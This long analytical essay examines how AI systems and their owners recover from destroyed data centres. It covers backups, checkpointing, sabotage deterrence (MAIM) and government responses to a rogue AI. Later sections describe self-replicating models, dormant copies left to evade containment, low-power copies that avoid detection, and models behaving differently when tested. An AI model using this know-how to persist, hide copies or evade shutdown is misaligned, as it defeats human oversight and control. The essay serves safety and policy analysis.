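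Officials at first expected full recovery to take two weeks. Within four days they raised the estimate to at least four weeks, according to Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea*. Two weeks after the fire they revised the number of affected systems from 647 to 709, which Sakshi Post's *South Korea: 36.7 per cent of online govt services restored after data centre fire* says drew public criticism. Moon (2025), in *NIRS's Daejeon data center fully back online*, reports that all the systems due for repair in Daejeon were working after 49 days. The remaining systems, which the government was moving to another centre in Daegu, took until 30 December.

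| Date | Days since the fire | Systems restored | Affected systems, by the count at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 4 | 91 | 647 |
| 6 October | 10 | 157 | 647 |
| 12 October | 16 | 260 | 709 |
| 14 November | 49 | 696 | 709 |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 | 709 |

Full recovery took 95 days, nearly seven times the first estimate. But if the number of working systems rose steadily between these dates, the average system was out of action for about 24 days. In the simplest version of the model, a recovery like this would favour the single site at an efficiency of 0.9, where the limit is 53 days. At 0.99, where the limit is 22 days, the two arrangements would be almost equal.

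An AI cluster that burned down would probably recover more slowly than Daejeon did, because most machines in Daejeon survived and officials could reactivate the second, third and fourth floors early. The 16 systems in the move to Daegu are a closer comparison. Only three were working after 49 days, and Moon describes staff still reconfiguring equipment and transferring application programs for the rest. The systems couldn't work until their data was usable in the new place, and making it usable takes much longer than copying a file.

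The average also doesn't account for how important each service was. The government restored its most important services first, but 10 of the 40 in the top grade were still down after 16 days. For some systems, a faster restart would not have helped. The shared drive that held civil servants' work files had no outside backup, so its owner could buy new servers but had no copy of the files to put on them.

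The government has since chosen different recovery times for different systems. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*, it is reclassifying about 15,000 public systems by importance and plans to run the 76 in the top class at two data centres at once, so that they can recover within an hour. It will start with 13 core systems, including the register of residents, by mid-2027. It also plans to replicate data for the Daejeon, Daegu and Gwangju centres by the end of 2027. The 76 systems are only about 0.5% of the total, so the government evidently thinks dual operation is worth the cost for a small minority.

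### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres tested the same idea. On 3 March 2026 Amazon expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that Amazon was still working on the other two Emirates zones and would next report on Bahrain in early 2027.

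When an attack is certain and destroys only one of ten sites, the model's limit is at most about 122 days, provided that distance reduces output by no more than 30%. On those assumptions, an owner who waited for one of Amazon's lost sites to return would have done better with ten sites. But Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* quotes Amazon's statement that most customers in the Emirates had resumed work in other regions "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible". Those customers recovered much faster than the buildings, although Amazon gave no figure for how long they took.

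This is good evidence that stored copies work where replacement computers are easy to rent. Amazon had working regions elsewhere, and many customers probably needed only ordinary servers. But a customer that had lost 32,000 AI chips would have had to find that many available in another region.

The events in Bahrain also show that a slow decision can lead to data loss. Drones damaged one zone there in March, and Amazon began recommending that customers move. Most did so before April, when disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Customers who had kept their data only in Bahrain and had not moved it by then lost it permanently. They could have copied it in the weeks between the two disruptions, while the region still worked, so the deciding stage affected whether they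 had anything to restart, as well as when.

Amazon acknowledged that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone design could withstand. The Emirates are now revising their plans for a major AI data centre project, and the options include dispersing the facilities and building underground. The Emirati government expects further attacks and has seen how long damaged sites stay closed, so it apparently doubts that it should rely on recovery alone.

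### Whether a restart needs people

People did most of the work in both recoveries. NIST lists teams that a recovery may need, including ones for servers, networks, databases, transport, purchasing and legal affairs. NIST also warns that a disaster may prevent staff from coming to work, and the organisation would then have to bring in employees from another area or hire contractors. A company with good backups and spare chips can therefore still be slow to recover if the only people who understand the system live near the site it has lost.

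Some systems can restart without anyone acting at the time. GitHub's software put a new site in charge without waiting for a human decision, and South Korea's plan for dual operation relies on one site taking over automatically from another. But automation removes the need for people during an emergency only if people have already bought the machines, opened the accounts and written the rules.

Nobody would have made them for an AI system acting without authorisation. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems had shown they could keep operating despite attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings. Models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. Agents also failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt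 to unexpected obstacles, so the researchers judged that long-term operation without people was not yet feasible.

These findings may date quickly. Some of the report's test results come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were no longer the leading models when it appeared, and according to the report, the length of tasks that agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) then reported that several models could set up working copies on other machines in a laboratory without human help. Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks the result would look far less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring, because the test machines had deliberate weaknesses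 and moving such large files is conspicuous.

According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic warned again in October 2026 that models might soon copy themselves without access to data centres, although the small models it described struggled to complete the whole process. Even a model that did this reliably would already have to be running to start another copy. If an attack stopped every running copy of an unauthorised system, and no person or other program was left to load a stored copy, the system's recovery time would have no upper limit.

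## What a restored copy has lost

Suppose an AI agent has managed a company's suppliers for three months when its cluster burns down, and the owner loads a stored copy of the weights onto new chips. The restored agent is as capable as it was on its first day, but it has no record of which orders it placed, which suppliers were unreliable or what it promised to whom. The system has survived if it consists only of its weights, but much of it is gone if it also includes those three months of work. How much a restored copy has lost depends on the state the agent had built up, and some kinds of state are far easier to back up than others.

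### What a running system holds besides its weights

The durations in this table are rough judgements.

| Part of the state | Can a backup hold it? | How long the backup stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Working context of current tasks | Yes, as text | Minutes to days |
| Notes and records | Yes | Years for settled facts, much less for prices or contacts |
| Later training | Yes, as a new weights file | As long as the original weights |
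| Unfinished plans | Yes, if the system wrote them down | Until circumstances change |
| Access to accounts | Partly, as passwords and keys | Until they expire or someone cancels them |
| The trust of others | No | Others decide |

To restore a model's working context, the owner needs only the weights and the complete text, including any reasoning that the model wrote without showing it to the user. As a model reads, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token, and keeps them in chip memory so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The owner doesn't need to save these numbers, because the same weights will compute practically the same ones from the text. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give figures for Llama 3 70B, an older open model, that imply about 164,000 of these numbers per token. At two bytes each, the numbers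 for a context of 100,000 tokens fill about 33 gigabytes, while the text takes up only about 400 kilobytes.

Notes and plans are also files. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes software that saves an agent's identity, memory and pending work so that it can continue on another machine or with another model. In their tests, an agent kept its memory and task history after they moved it to a new host and replaced the model. The moves were planned, so the old copy could stop and save its state first, which would not be possible in a fire. They also interrupted one task deliberately, and it resumed from its saved state. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that an agent behaves the same way after a move.

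Access is harder to restore. Backups can refer to passwords and keys without containing them, so the new machine has to get them from somewhere else. An AI system acting without authorisation has nobody to ask for replacements, whereas a company can ask its bank.

A backup can't store trust in an agent, because that trust depends on other people. Zhao and Zhao point out that if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, and they can't both safely act as its only successor. Zhao and Zhao's software can reject requests from an outdated copy, but it can't stop a copy with its own working passwords from dealing directly with a bank, so the bank has to decide which copy to recognise.

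A restored agent can also lose its assigned character, or persona, while still giving sensible replies, so an owner who checks only the replies could miss the loss. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a software fault that affected agents with personas. When the agents resumed work, the software reloaded their conversation history but left the persona out of their standing instructions. Some agents went on conversing appropriately while identifying themselves as the underlying software. Even after conversation had recovered, only 1 of 18 still acted as its persona, compared with 17 of 17 whose instructions were intact. Restoring the instructions restored the persona.

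### How often to save

The recovery point is the moment of the last usable backup, and whatever came after it is lost. For the weights, that point is the end of training. For everything else, it depends on how often the owner saves. With fewer saves, each failure loses more work, but frequent saves also waste time if the system has to pause for them.

The standard rule for balancing the two dates from 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a simplified derivation. Let *d* be the time one save takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. The system then spends a share *d*/*T* of its time saving. A failure at a random moment comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 of work, so the share of time lost to failures is *T*/(2*M*). The total is

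*d*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. This gives

*T* = √(2*dM*).

If a save takes one minute and failures come every 24 hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 1,440), or about 54 minutes.

| Interval between saves | Time spent saving | Time lost to failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.4% |
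| 54 minutes | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 2 hours | 0.8% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 6 hours | 0.3% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

The best interval also depends on how many machines have to work together. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes that the mean time between failures falls in proportion to the number of machines. If each chip fails once a year, a running copy on eight chips fails about every 46 days and should save every six hours. A training run that needs all 32,000 chips of the imagined system fails about every 16 minutes, so it should save about every six minutes and would waste about 35% of its time. If a save took one second instead of one minute, the waste would fall to about 4.5%.

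The rule is an approximation. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) says it holds only if the time between failures is much longer than the time a save takes, and recommends it as a starting point for experiments. In the example, a one-hour recovery lengthens the best interval only from 54 minutes to 56, according to the fuller formula that Saxena and colleagues derive.

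Errors that take a long time to notice are a bigger problem, because the latest backup may already contain them. Saxena and colleagues find that in that case the best interval between backups is at least as long as the time it takes to notice an error. An owner who also keeps older backups can save more often and restore one from before the error, but loses all the work done since that backup.

### An attacker who chooses the moment

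*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average loss is half the interval between saves, however failures are distributed. But this assumes that failures don't depend on when saves happen. An attacker who knows the schedule can strike just before a save and destroy the whole interval's work, which is 54 minutes instead of the average 27.

If that were the only difference, the owner could replace *T*/2 with *T* in the calculation, and the best interval would become √(*dM*), or about 38 minutes. But the attacker also decides how often to strike, so past failures are a poor guide to *M*. If disasters have destroyed a site once every 20 years on average, the rule gives a one-minute save every 3.2 days. That interval is sensible for fires, but an attacker could wait until the third day, or until the three days in which the system closes its most important contracts.

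The attacker might also damage the backups first and the cluster later. The owner would then have to restore from the last undamaged backup, which could be months old. An owner who expects attacks should therefore decide how much work it can bear to lose and save often enough to stay within that limit, whatever the formula recommends. It should also keep some older backups disconnected from the network.

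### Saving every change at a distance

If the owner cannot accept any loss, saving every minute is not enough. The system has to send each change to a distant site and wait for confirmation before it continues. Otherwise an attack could destroy a change that someone had already acted on. Over 10,000 km, each confirmation takes at least 100 milliseconds. A running copy that normally writes a token every 16 milliseconds would need 116 milliseconds per token if it had to confirm each one, so it would run at about a seventh of its normal speed.

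This brings back the delay that keeping the copies together was meant to avoid. A backup site 83 km away would cut the delay to about a millisecond, but a single event could more easily affect both sites.

As with agreement between distant sites, only actions that nobody can safely repeat or undo, such as payments, need this protection. A restored agent can redo its lost reasoning, and a training run can repeat its lost steps with the same data. The software that Zhao and Zhao describe gives each outside action a unique number and records the action before taking it. After a crash, the software can check whether the action took place or, if the other party recognises the number, safely repeat the request. If it can do neither, it stops rather than risk a second payment. An owner who has a distant site confirm only these records adds 100 milliseconds to each payment without slowing the rest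 of the work.

The system can send everything else to the distant site continuously, without waiting for replies. If each of the imagined system's 4,000 copies writes about 2,000 tokens a second, they produce 8 million tokens a second in total. At about 4 bytes a token, this text would fill a quarter of a 1-gigabit line. Sending the keys and values as well would take about 21 terabits per second at Llama 3's rate per token, but the restored system can recompute them from the text.

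| Loss the owner can bear | What the system sends away | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every change, confirmed before work continues | At least 100 milliseconds per change |
| About the last second | All text, continuously | A 1-gigabit line and 2.8 TB of storage a day |
| The last day | Notes and plans, once a day | Less than storing the weights, if they fill under 1 TB |
| Everything since training | Nothing new | $370 a month for 20 copies of the weights |

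Accepting the loss of one second therefore removes nearly all the delay. At Google Cloud's standard rate, storing one day's text costs about $50 a month and storing a year's costs about $19,000 a month, compared with about $290 million for the chips. Stored copies can replace nearby running ones unless the work consists of rapid shared decisions that nobody can repeat or undo.

### How a stored model ages

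A weights file doesn't deteriorate if its owner keeps checking the copies, but other models improve while it is in storage. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, the best models gain about 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so a copy of GPT-5 stored at its release and restarted 13 months later, when Astra came out, would have been 17 points behind.

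The restored model would still do everything it could do before. An owner who uses it to translate letters might hardly notice the difference, but one who competes for customers or has to defend computers against newer models would be at a disadvantage. The model would also know nothing of events since its training unless someone supplied the information.

The owner can avoid this ageing by loading the saved notes onto a newer model. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small open models 48 artificial histories to remember and compared how well each answered questions from its own notes and from the other's. Using the other's notes raised one model's accuracy by 9.9 percentage points and lowered the other's by 13.3. One model had kept more of the important evidence in an earlier check, which probably explains much of the difference. When the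 models instead recorded facts in a fixed format, exchanging records made almost no difference.

The form of the backup also determines whether the owner can repair it. When Goyal and Ray tried to improve inherited notes using only the notes themselves, none of the 48 recovered 90% of the accuracy the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original history, 34 of the 48 did in one direction. The models were far smaller than current leading ones, and better models may write better notes. But no model can recover a fact missing from the notes, so the full text is worth keeping, especially since it costs little to store.

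### The model, the instance and the thread

Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights led to a debate about whether this preserves anything that matters to the AI itself. Part of that debate uses distinctions that the philosopher David Chalmers drew between the things a person might be talking to:

- The model is the abstract mathematical function that the weights define.
- A hardware instance is a particular set of chips running the model.
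- A thread is one continuing conversation, whichever chips or models handle it.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to entities tied to threads, rather than to a model or hardware. As Beckmann and Butlin explain his reasons, a model does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because different data centres may handle successive parts of a conversation, and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

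Beckmann and Butlin themselves favour a narrower unit, the virtual instance, which is one model running one conversation. It ends if another model takes over. They are partly answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that only a transcript and similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting individual. They reply that the keys and values carry much more. Even 100 tokens of text give Llama 3 70B 64,000 separate links to draw on when it processes the next token.

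This dispute matters less for backups if the owner has saved both the transcript and the exact weights, because the restored system can then rebuild the keys and values. It then has all the connections that Beckmann and Butlin consider important, unless the interruption itself ends the individual. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers whether a language model's "I" could mean a similar combination, the model plus the suspended state of one conversation. A backup of the weights alone preserves the model but no conversation.

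*Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, argues that keeping the weights probably would not help any individual survive. It compares weights to a person's DNA. Nobody would expect to survive death if scientists later used their DNA to create someone new. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is weakened by the fact that weights, unlike DNA, encode psychology, but argues that even a distant double with the same genes and psychology would not make someone's death survivable. Keeping every machine that had run the model might preserve hardware instances, but three AI models consulted for the essay estimated that this would cost a million to a hundred million times as much as storing one copy.

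Another essay, *model weight preservation is not enough*, argues for saving as many conversations as possible along with the weights. *Model weight preservation* replies that saved chats would do little for survival, because the weights contain far more of the psychology. This argument may be right about a brief chat, but it is less convincing for an agent with months of notes and commitments.

The debate matters little to an owner who only wants the work done, but it matters more for predicting what an AI system would try to protect. A system that identified with its weights might regard stored copies as enough, while one that identified with a thread would also need its transcript. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes experiments on whether models can identify with different things, including their weights, instance and character, and whether this changes their behaviour.

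### Whether a small file can replace a large one

If the goal is to preserve an agent's character, the weights may not be the most important file. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that text files of about 50 kilobytes define some agents. A 1 TB weights file is 20 million times that size. If a widely available model can run the agent from its text files, the owner doesn't need to store any weights, because many other people already do.

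To test how much such files affect behaviour, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Four agents with the same model but different personality files averaged between 9 and 261 words per post or comment. When they kept the default files and changed the model instead, the averages ranged from 92 to 216. They concluded that the personality file had the larger effect. But the result depends on which files they chose, since the 9-word agent had instructions to speak rarely. Word counts are also a poor measure of ability, and a text file cannot give a weak model the skills of a strong one.

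The same files can also have different effects on different models. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same persona, memories and rules, then pressed them to break workplace policies. Gemma complied in 97.1% of cases, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Reloading the files on the same model changed the result by less than one point. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two.

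Two of the three differences between models were statistically significant, one only just, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The drift was therefore small, and one pair of models behaved almost alike. But every model stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including the runs in which it later broke them. Asking a restored agent whether it has changed is thus a poor test, and the owner has to compare its behavior instead.

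Small files are a good backup for an agent valued for its manner, memories and instructions, but not for one valued for abilities that only its own weights provide. An agent restored from small files also depends on the companies that run the available models, and those companies can refuse to serve it.

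## Whether an attacker wants to destroy the system or to stop it for a while

A backup that preserves the weights and every note defeats an attacker who wants to erase the system, but it does not prevent an outage. An attacker who only wants to stop the system for a month may still succeed completely.

Erasing a model is also much harder than delaying it, because the attacker has to find every copy. If there are 100 stored copies and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To delay the model, the attacker only has to stop the running copies, which may all be in one building.

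### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most developed case for delay in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state, and that a state that built it and lost control could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage any project that gets close. If all states expect this, none can count on finishing such a project, and superintelligence arrives later than it otherwise would. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

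The project they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Hendrycks and his co-authors list the possible attacks in order of severity: espionage, then covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. Some of these attacks would damage files as well as equipment, but none depends on finding every backup. The attacker aims to disable a project before it nears completion, and an owner with 100 intact copies of an unfinished model may still be unable to finish it.

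Protecting the equipment is much harder than protecting the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction.

### Whether a rival with safe backups is still deterred

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from the last good version. Attacks on hardware would probably miss much of it. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have.

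Suppose the imagined system of 4,000 running copies needs 365 days of work to finish a project. A rival disables its cluster after every 30 days of work, and each recovery takes 68 days, as it did for the owner who had to find 32,000 chips. If each attack also destroyed all the work so far, the project would never get past 30 days of progress. With up-to-date backups, the owner keeps the work and finishes after 12 attacks, in about 3.2 years instead of the one year it would take without attacks.

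The backups have turned certain failure into a delay of a little over two years. But if each attack also destroyed the chips, replacing them at about $31,000 each would cost nearly $1 billion per attack, or about $12 billion in all. The attacker would also risk retaliation for repeatedly striking a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

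Whether a two-year delay would deter a rival depends on what the rival hopes to gain. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains from success. If sabotage can't guarantee failure, MIRI thinks the prospect of delay would not deter a state that expects to win lasting global dominance or fears that its rival will. The threat would then have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

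Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make the related objection that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or carries on until someone sabotages it. If the two losses are about equal, the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason to give up. Safe backups strengthen this objection, because a state that carries on at least keeps its weights after sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the policy can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It is meant to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can set up a more stable arrangement with inspections. A state that races anyway must spend heavily to protect its project, which leaves less for research and reveals its intentions. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods may persuade it to use safer ones.

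Backups weaken this reply less than they first appear to. Scattering copies of the weights costs a few hundred dollars a month and reveals almost nothing, so backups alone do not impose the costs that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. But backups do not remove the delay, and an owner who wants to avoid it needs spare chips, more sites or a buried data centre, all of which are expensive and hard to conceal. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that powerful states could block a rival's supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would lengthen the slowest stage of recovery.

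MIRI's essay is still persuasive about deterrence in the strict sense. A determined state might accept the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that no state would race at all costs against a firm response, but this is untested. The essay's author reports that in exercises simulating an AI race, the two sides often sabotaged each other covertly and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI would prefer states to act earlier, by monitoring and restricting chip factories or large concentrations of chips. These limits would work equally well against a rival with excellent backups, because a weights file cannot replace missing chips.

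Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. But Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, so that each can still stop the other. Scattered backups probably fit both approaches. A fully equipped spare cluster would fit the first but could undermine the second, because sabotage would no longer cause the delay that makes it worth threatening.

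### A 30-day outage in a slow and a fast contest

The same outage can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how quickly the rival catches up. Suppose a leader is 180 days ahead at the ordinary pace of development, roughly the lead that Wildeford and Delaney gave the United States over China for 2022 to 2025. An attack then stops the leader for 30 days while the rival continues.

In the slow contest, both sides develop AI at the ordinary pace. In the fast one, both have automated their research and work ten times faster, the speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example.

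| | Slow contest | Fast contest |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage before the attack | 180 days of development | 180 days of development |
| Rival's progress during the outage | 30 days | 300 days |
| Position when the leader restarts | leader 150 days ahead | rival 120 days ahead |
| Longest outage before the leader falls behind | 180 days | 18 days |

If both sides continue at the same speed after the restart, the leader is still ahead in the slow contest but behind in the fast one. In general, a leader with an advantage of *L* days of ordinary development loses it when the outage lasts longer than *L*/*s* days, where *s* is how many times faster than ordinary both sides develop.

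Backups help the leader in the fast contest only if chips are ready to run them. An owner who needs 68 days to recover falls 500 days of development behind. An owner with idle chips who recovers in two hours loses less than a day of development, even if development runs at ten times the ordinary speed. A leader who expects a fast contest therefore has good reason to pay for an active standby that would waste money in a slow one.

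The result changes if only the leader has automated its research. Suppose the leader needs another 90 days to reach superintelligence, while the rival is 180 days from starting its own recursion. A 30-day outage moves the leader's finish from day 90 to day 120, when the rival still hasn't begun. A single attack then does little more than give the rival time to attack again or negotiate. A rival this far behind would therefore need to sabotage the leader repeatedly, risking retaliation.

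The value of a temporary outage also depends on how long a recursion takes, which is disputed. MIRI cites the view that a recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. If a recursion took two weeks, even a short outage would be extremely valuable to the rival, but the rival would have to notice the recursion and strike within those two weeks. If it took a year, there would be time for several attacks and several recoveries.

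### Erasing a rogue system

Governments that face an AI system acting without authorisation may want to destroy it, since stopping it temporarily only postpones the danger. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which the system has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. He examines three responses that could have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

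- Nuclear explosions high above the ground would create electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics and power networks over a wide area.
- A shutdown of the global internet would make it harder for the system to spread or for its copies to coordinate.
- Specialised AI tools would either compete with the rogue system for computing power or try to find and remove it.

Vermeer finds none of the three reliable. The effects of a pulse are very uncertain, partly because buildings shield the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is probably impossible, and even a partial one would disrupt services that people depend on. He thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative, might get out of control and might lose to a capable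 opponent.

Even a successful internet shutdown would, in his words, "contain, but not eradicate" the rogue system. Its running copies could no longer coordinate easily, but they could keep working on the machines they already occupied, and stored copies would be unaffected. People would then have to remove the system some other way, without the internet to help them organise.

He also warns that attacking with an electromagnetic pulse would be extremely counterproductive if the system could recover from backups, because people would have crippled the computers, communications and power they needed to fight it. The warning assumes that the system would still have working machines. If the pulse destroyed those too, people would have to repair their own power supply and computers to recover, and might rebuild what a surviving copy needed.

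Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, so his findings do not show that a rogue system would be unstoppable in general. Those measures are the obvious way to stop a system whose running copies are all in one cluster. He argues that governments would have better options if they had planned and coordinated with other countries beforehand. Because existing tools are so weak, he emphasises preventing such a crisis most.

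### Containing the system before neutralising it

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into steps that correspond closely to delay and erasure. Containment takes away the system's freedom to operate, and neutralisation then removes the threat. Responders should finish neutralising the system before they relax containment, because otherwise they "reset the clock" to the conditions that existed before they acted.

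Dormant copies, which he calls clones, make this second step difficult. A system that resists human control might leave some behind before responders contain it, and these copies could become active again when networks and computers return to normal. Even without such preparation, ordinary restarts could bring the system back. After months with no sign of it, responders might reasonably want to restore services, but they still couldn't be sure they had removed it.

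Gruetzemacher considers Vermeer's AI tools more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because they would take time to find and remove copies, whereas cutting off power or networks works at once. If responders can't be confident that they have found every copy, they can leave some containment measures in place indefinitely, such as restoring power but keeping networks disconnected. Gruetzemacher calls this a sure but extreme and very costly way to neutralise the threat. Replacing the affected networks and computers would also give responders nearly complete confidence that the threat had been neutralised. He thinks governments are unlikely to choose this course unless the damage has come close to threatening human survival.

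The burden of waiting therefore falls almost entirely on the people containing the system. Delay barely affects a stored file, but a society without its networks may struggle to supply food and medicine. Responders can wait much longer if they can keep containment narrow, for example by controlling only large clusters of AI chips, than if they have to shut down the internet.

In some incidents, a temporary stop is enough. Gruetzemacher distinguishes systems that deliberately resist control from accidents in which many AI systems react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Breaking the connection between the systems should stop the dangerous behaviour. Responders still have to correct the cause before restarting, but they may only need to disable the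 mechanism through which the systems coordinated. Stored copies are useful in such a case because their owners can use them to restore normal service.

### What defenders can see

An attacker has to find an AI system before stopping or erasing it, and running copies are much easier to find than stored ones. The table compares forms of the imagined system, and its power figures include cooling.

| Form | Approximate power use | Network use | Share of the full work |
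|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 running copies | 80 to 100 megawatts | constant, between copies and with users | 100% |
| 40 running copies | 0.8 to 1 megawatt | less, but regular | 1% |
| One running copy | 20 to 25 kilowatts | whenever it acts on the outside world | 0.025% |
| A stored copy on a disconnected disk | none | none | 0% |

A system becomes harder to detect as it shrinks, but it also does less. A stored copy is almost undetectable because it does nothing. Defenders who can't find the disks can watch for the hardware that a full restart would need. A single restarted copy would be harder to catch, because they would have to notice a load of about 20 kilowatts among millions of ordinary machines.

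Governments watching a rival state have a similar advantage with large sites. Hendrycks and colleagues think that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. They also argue that governments can control chips directly because chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical objects. Stored weights resemble algorithms and data in this respect. A rival cannot learn how many backups exist by counting data centres from above, and should assume there are some.

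AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that data centres and chips are poor measures of progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. A rival might also advance through better algorithms that need no unusual hardware. The essay's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025. Research is even harder to track when it is spread over many laboratories and sites.

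Visibility therefore helps an attacker choose a target more than decide whether to strike. A large cluster that serves ordinary customers looks much like one doing automated research. Hendrycks and colleagues would use inspections to tell them apart, possibly with AI inspectors that keep a site's code confidential and report only whether the site is following the rules. But according to the AI Frontiers essay, some of this technology does not exist yet and might not arrive in time.

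### What an attacker gains from a stored copy

An attacker who finds a stored copy can steal it as well as delete it. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, and could use stolen models to stay competitive even if its own developers fell behind. Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of weights among the covert attacks on a rival's project. A reply in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, written in defense of the proposal, explains that theft belongs on the list because it narrows the gap between the two states.

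Theft can reduce a leader's advantage more than an outage does. In the slow contest, a 30-day outage cuts the advantage from 180 days to 150. If the rival instead steals the newest weights and has the chips to run them, most of the 180 days may disappear at once, although the leader's research staff and unpublished methods would still give it some advantage. Stealing a copy that is 90 days old would remove at most half of the advantage.

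A state can scatter backups of old versions widely at little risk, since a rival gains less from stealing them, and keep the newest version at a few well-guarded sites. But if it lost all of those sites, it would have to restart from an older model.

An AI system acting without authorisation still has its stored copy if someone steals the weights by copying them, but each extra copy gives defenders something else to capture and study. Researchers could run a captured copy on an isolated machine and test what it can do, how it responds to pressure and which countermeasures work against it. Because stored copies are exact, the captured copy's checksum would also identify any other unaltered copies investigators found. All the copies have the same weights, so a weakness in one is likely to be a weakness in all of them.

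Captured weights are limited as evidence because a capable model might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. The weights alone would also not reveal what the running system was planning or where its other copies were.
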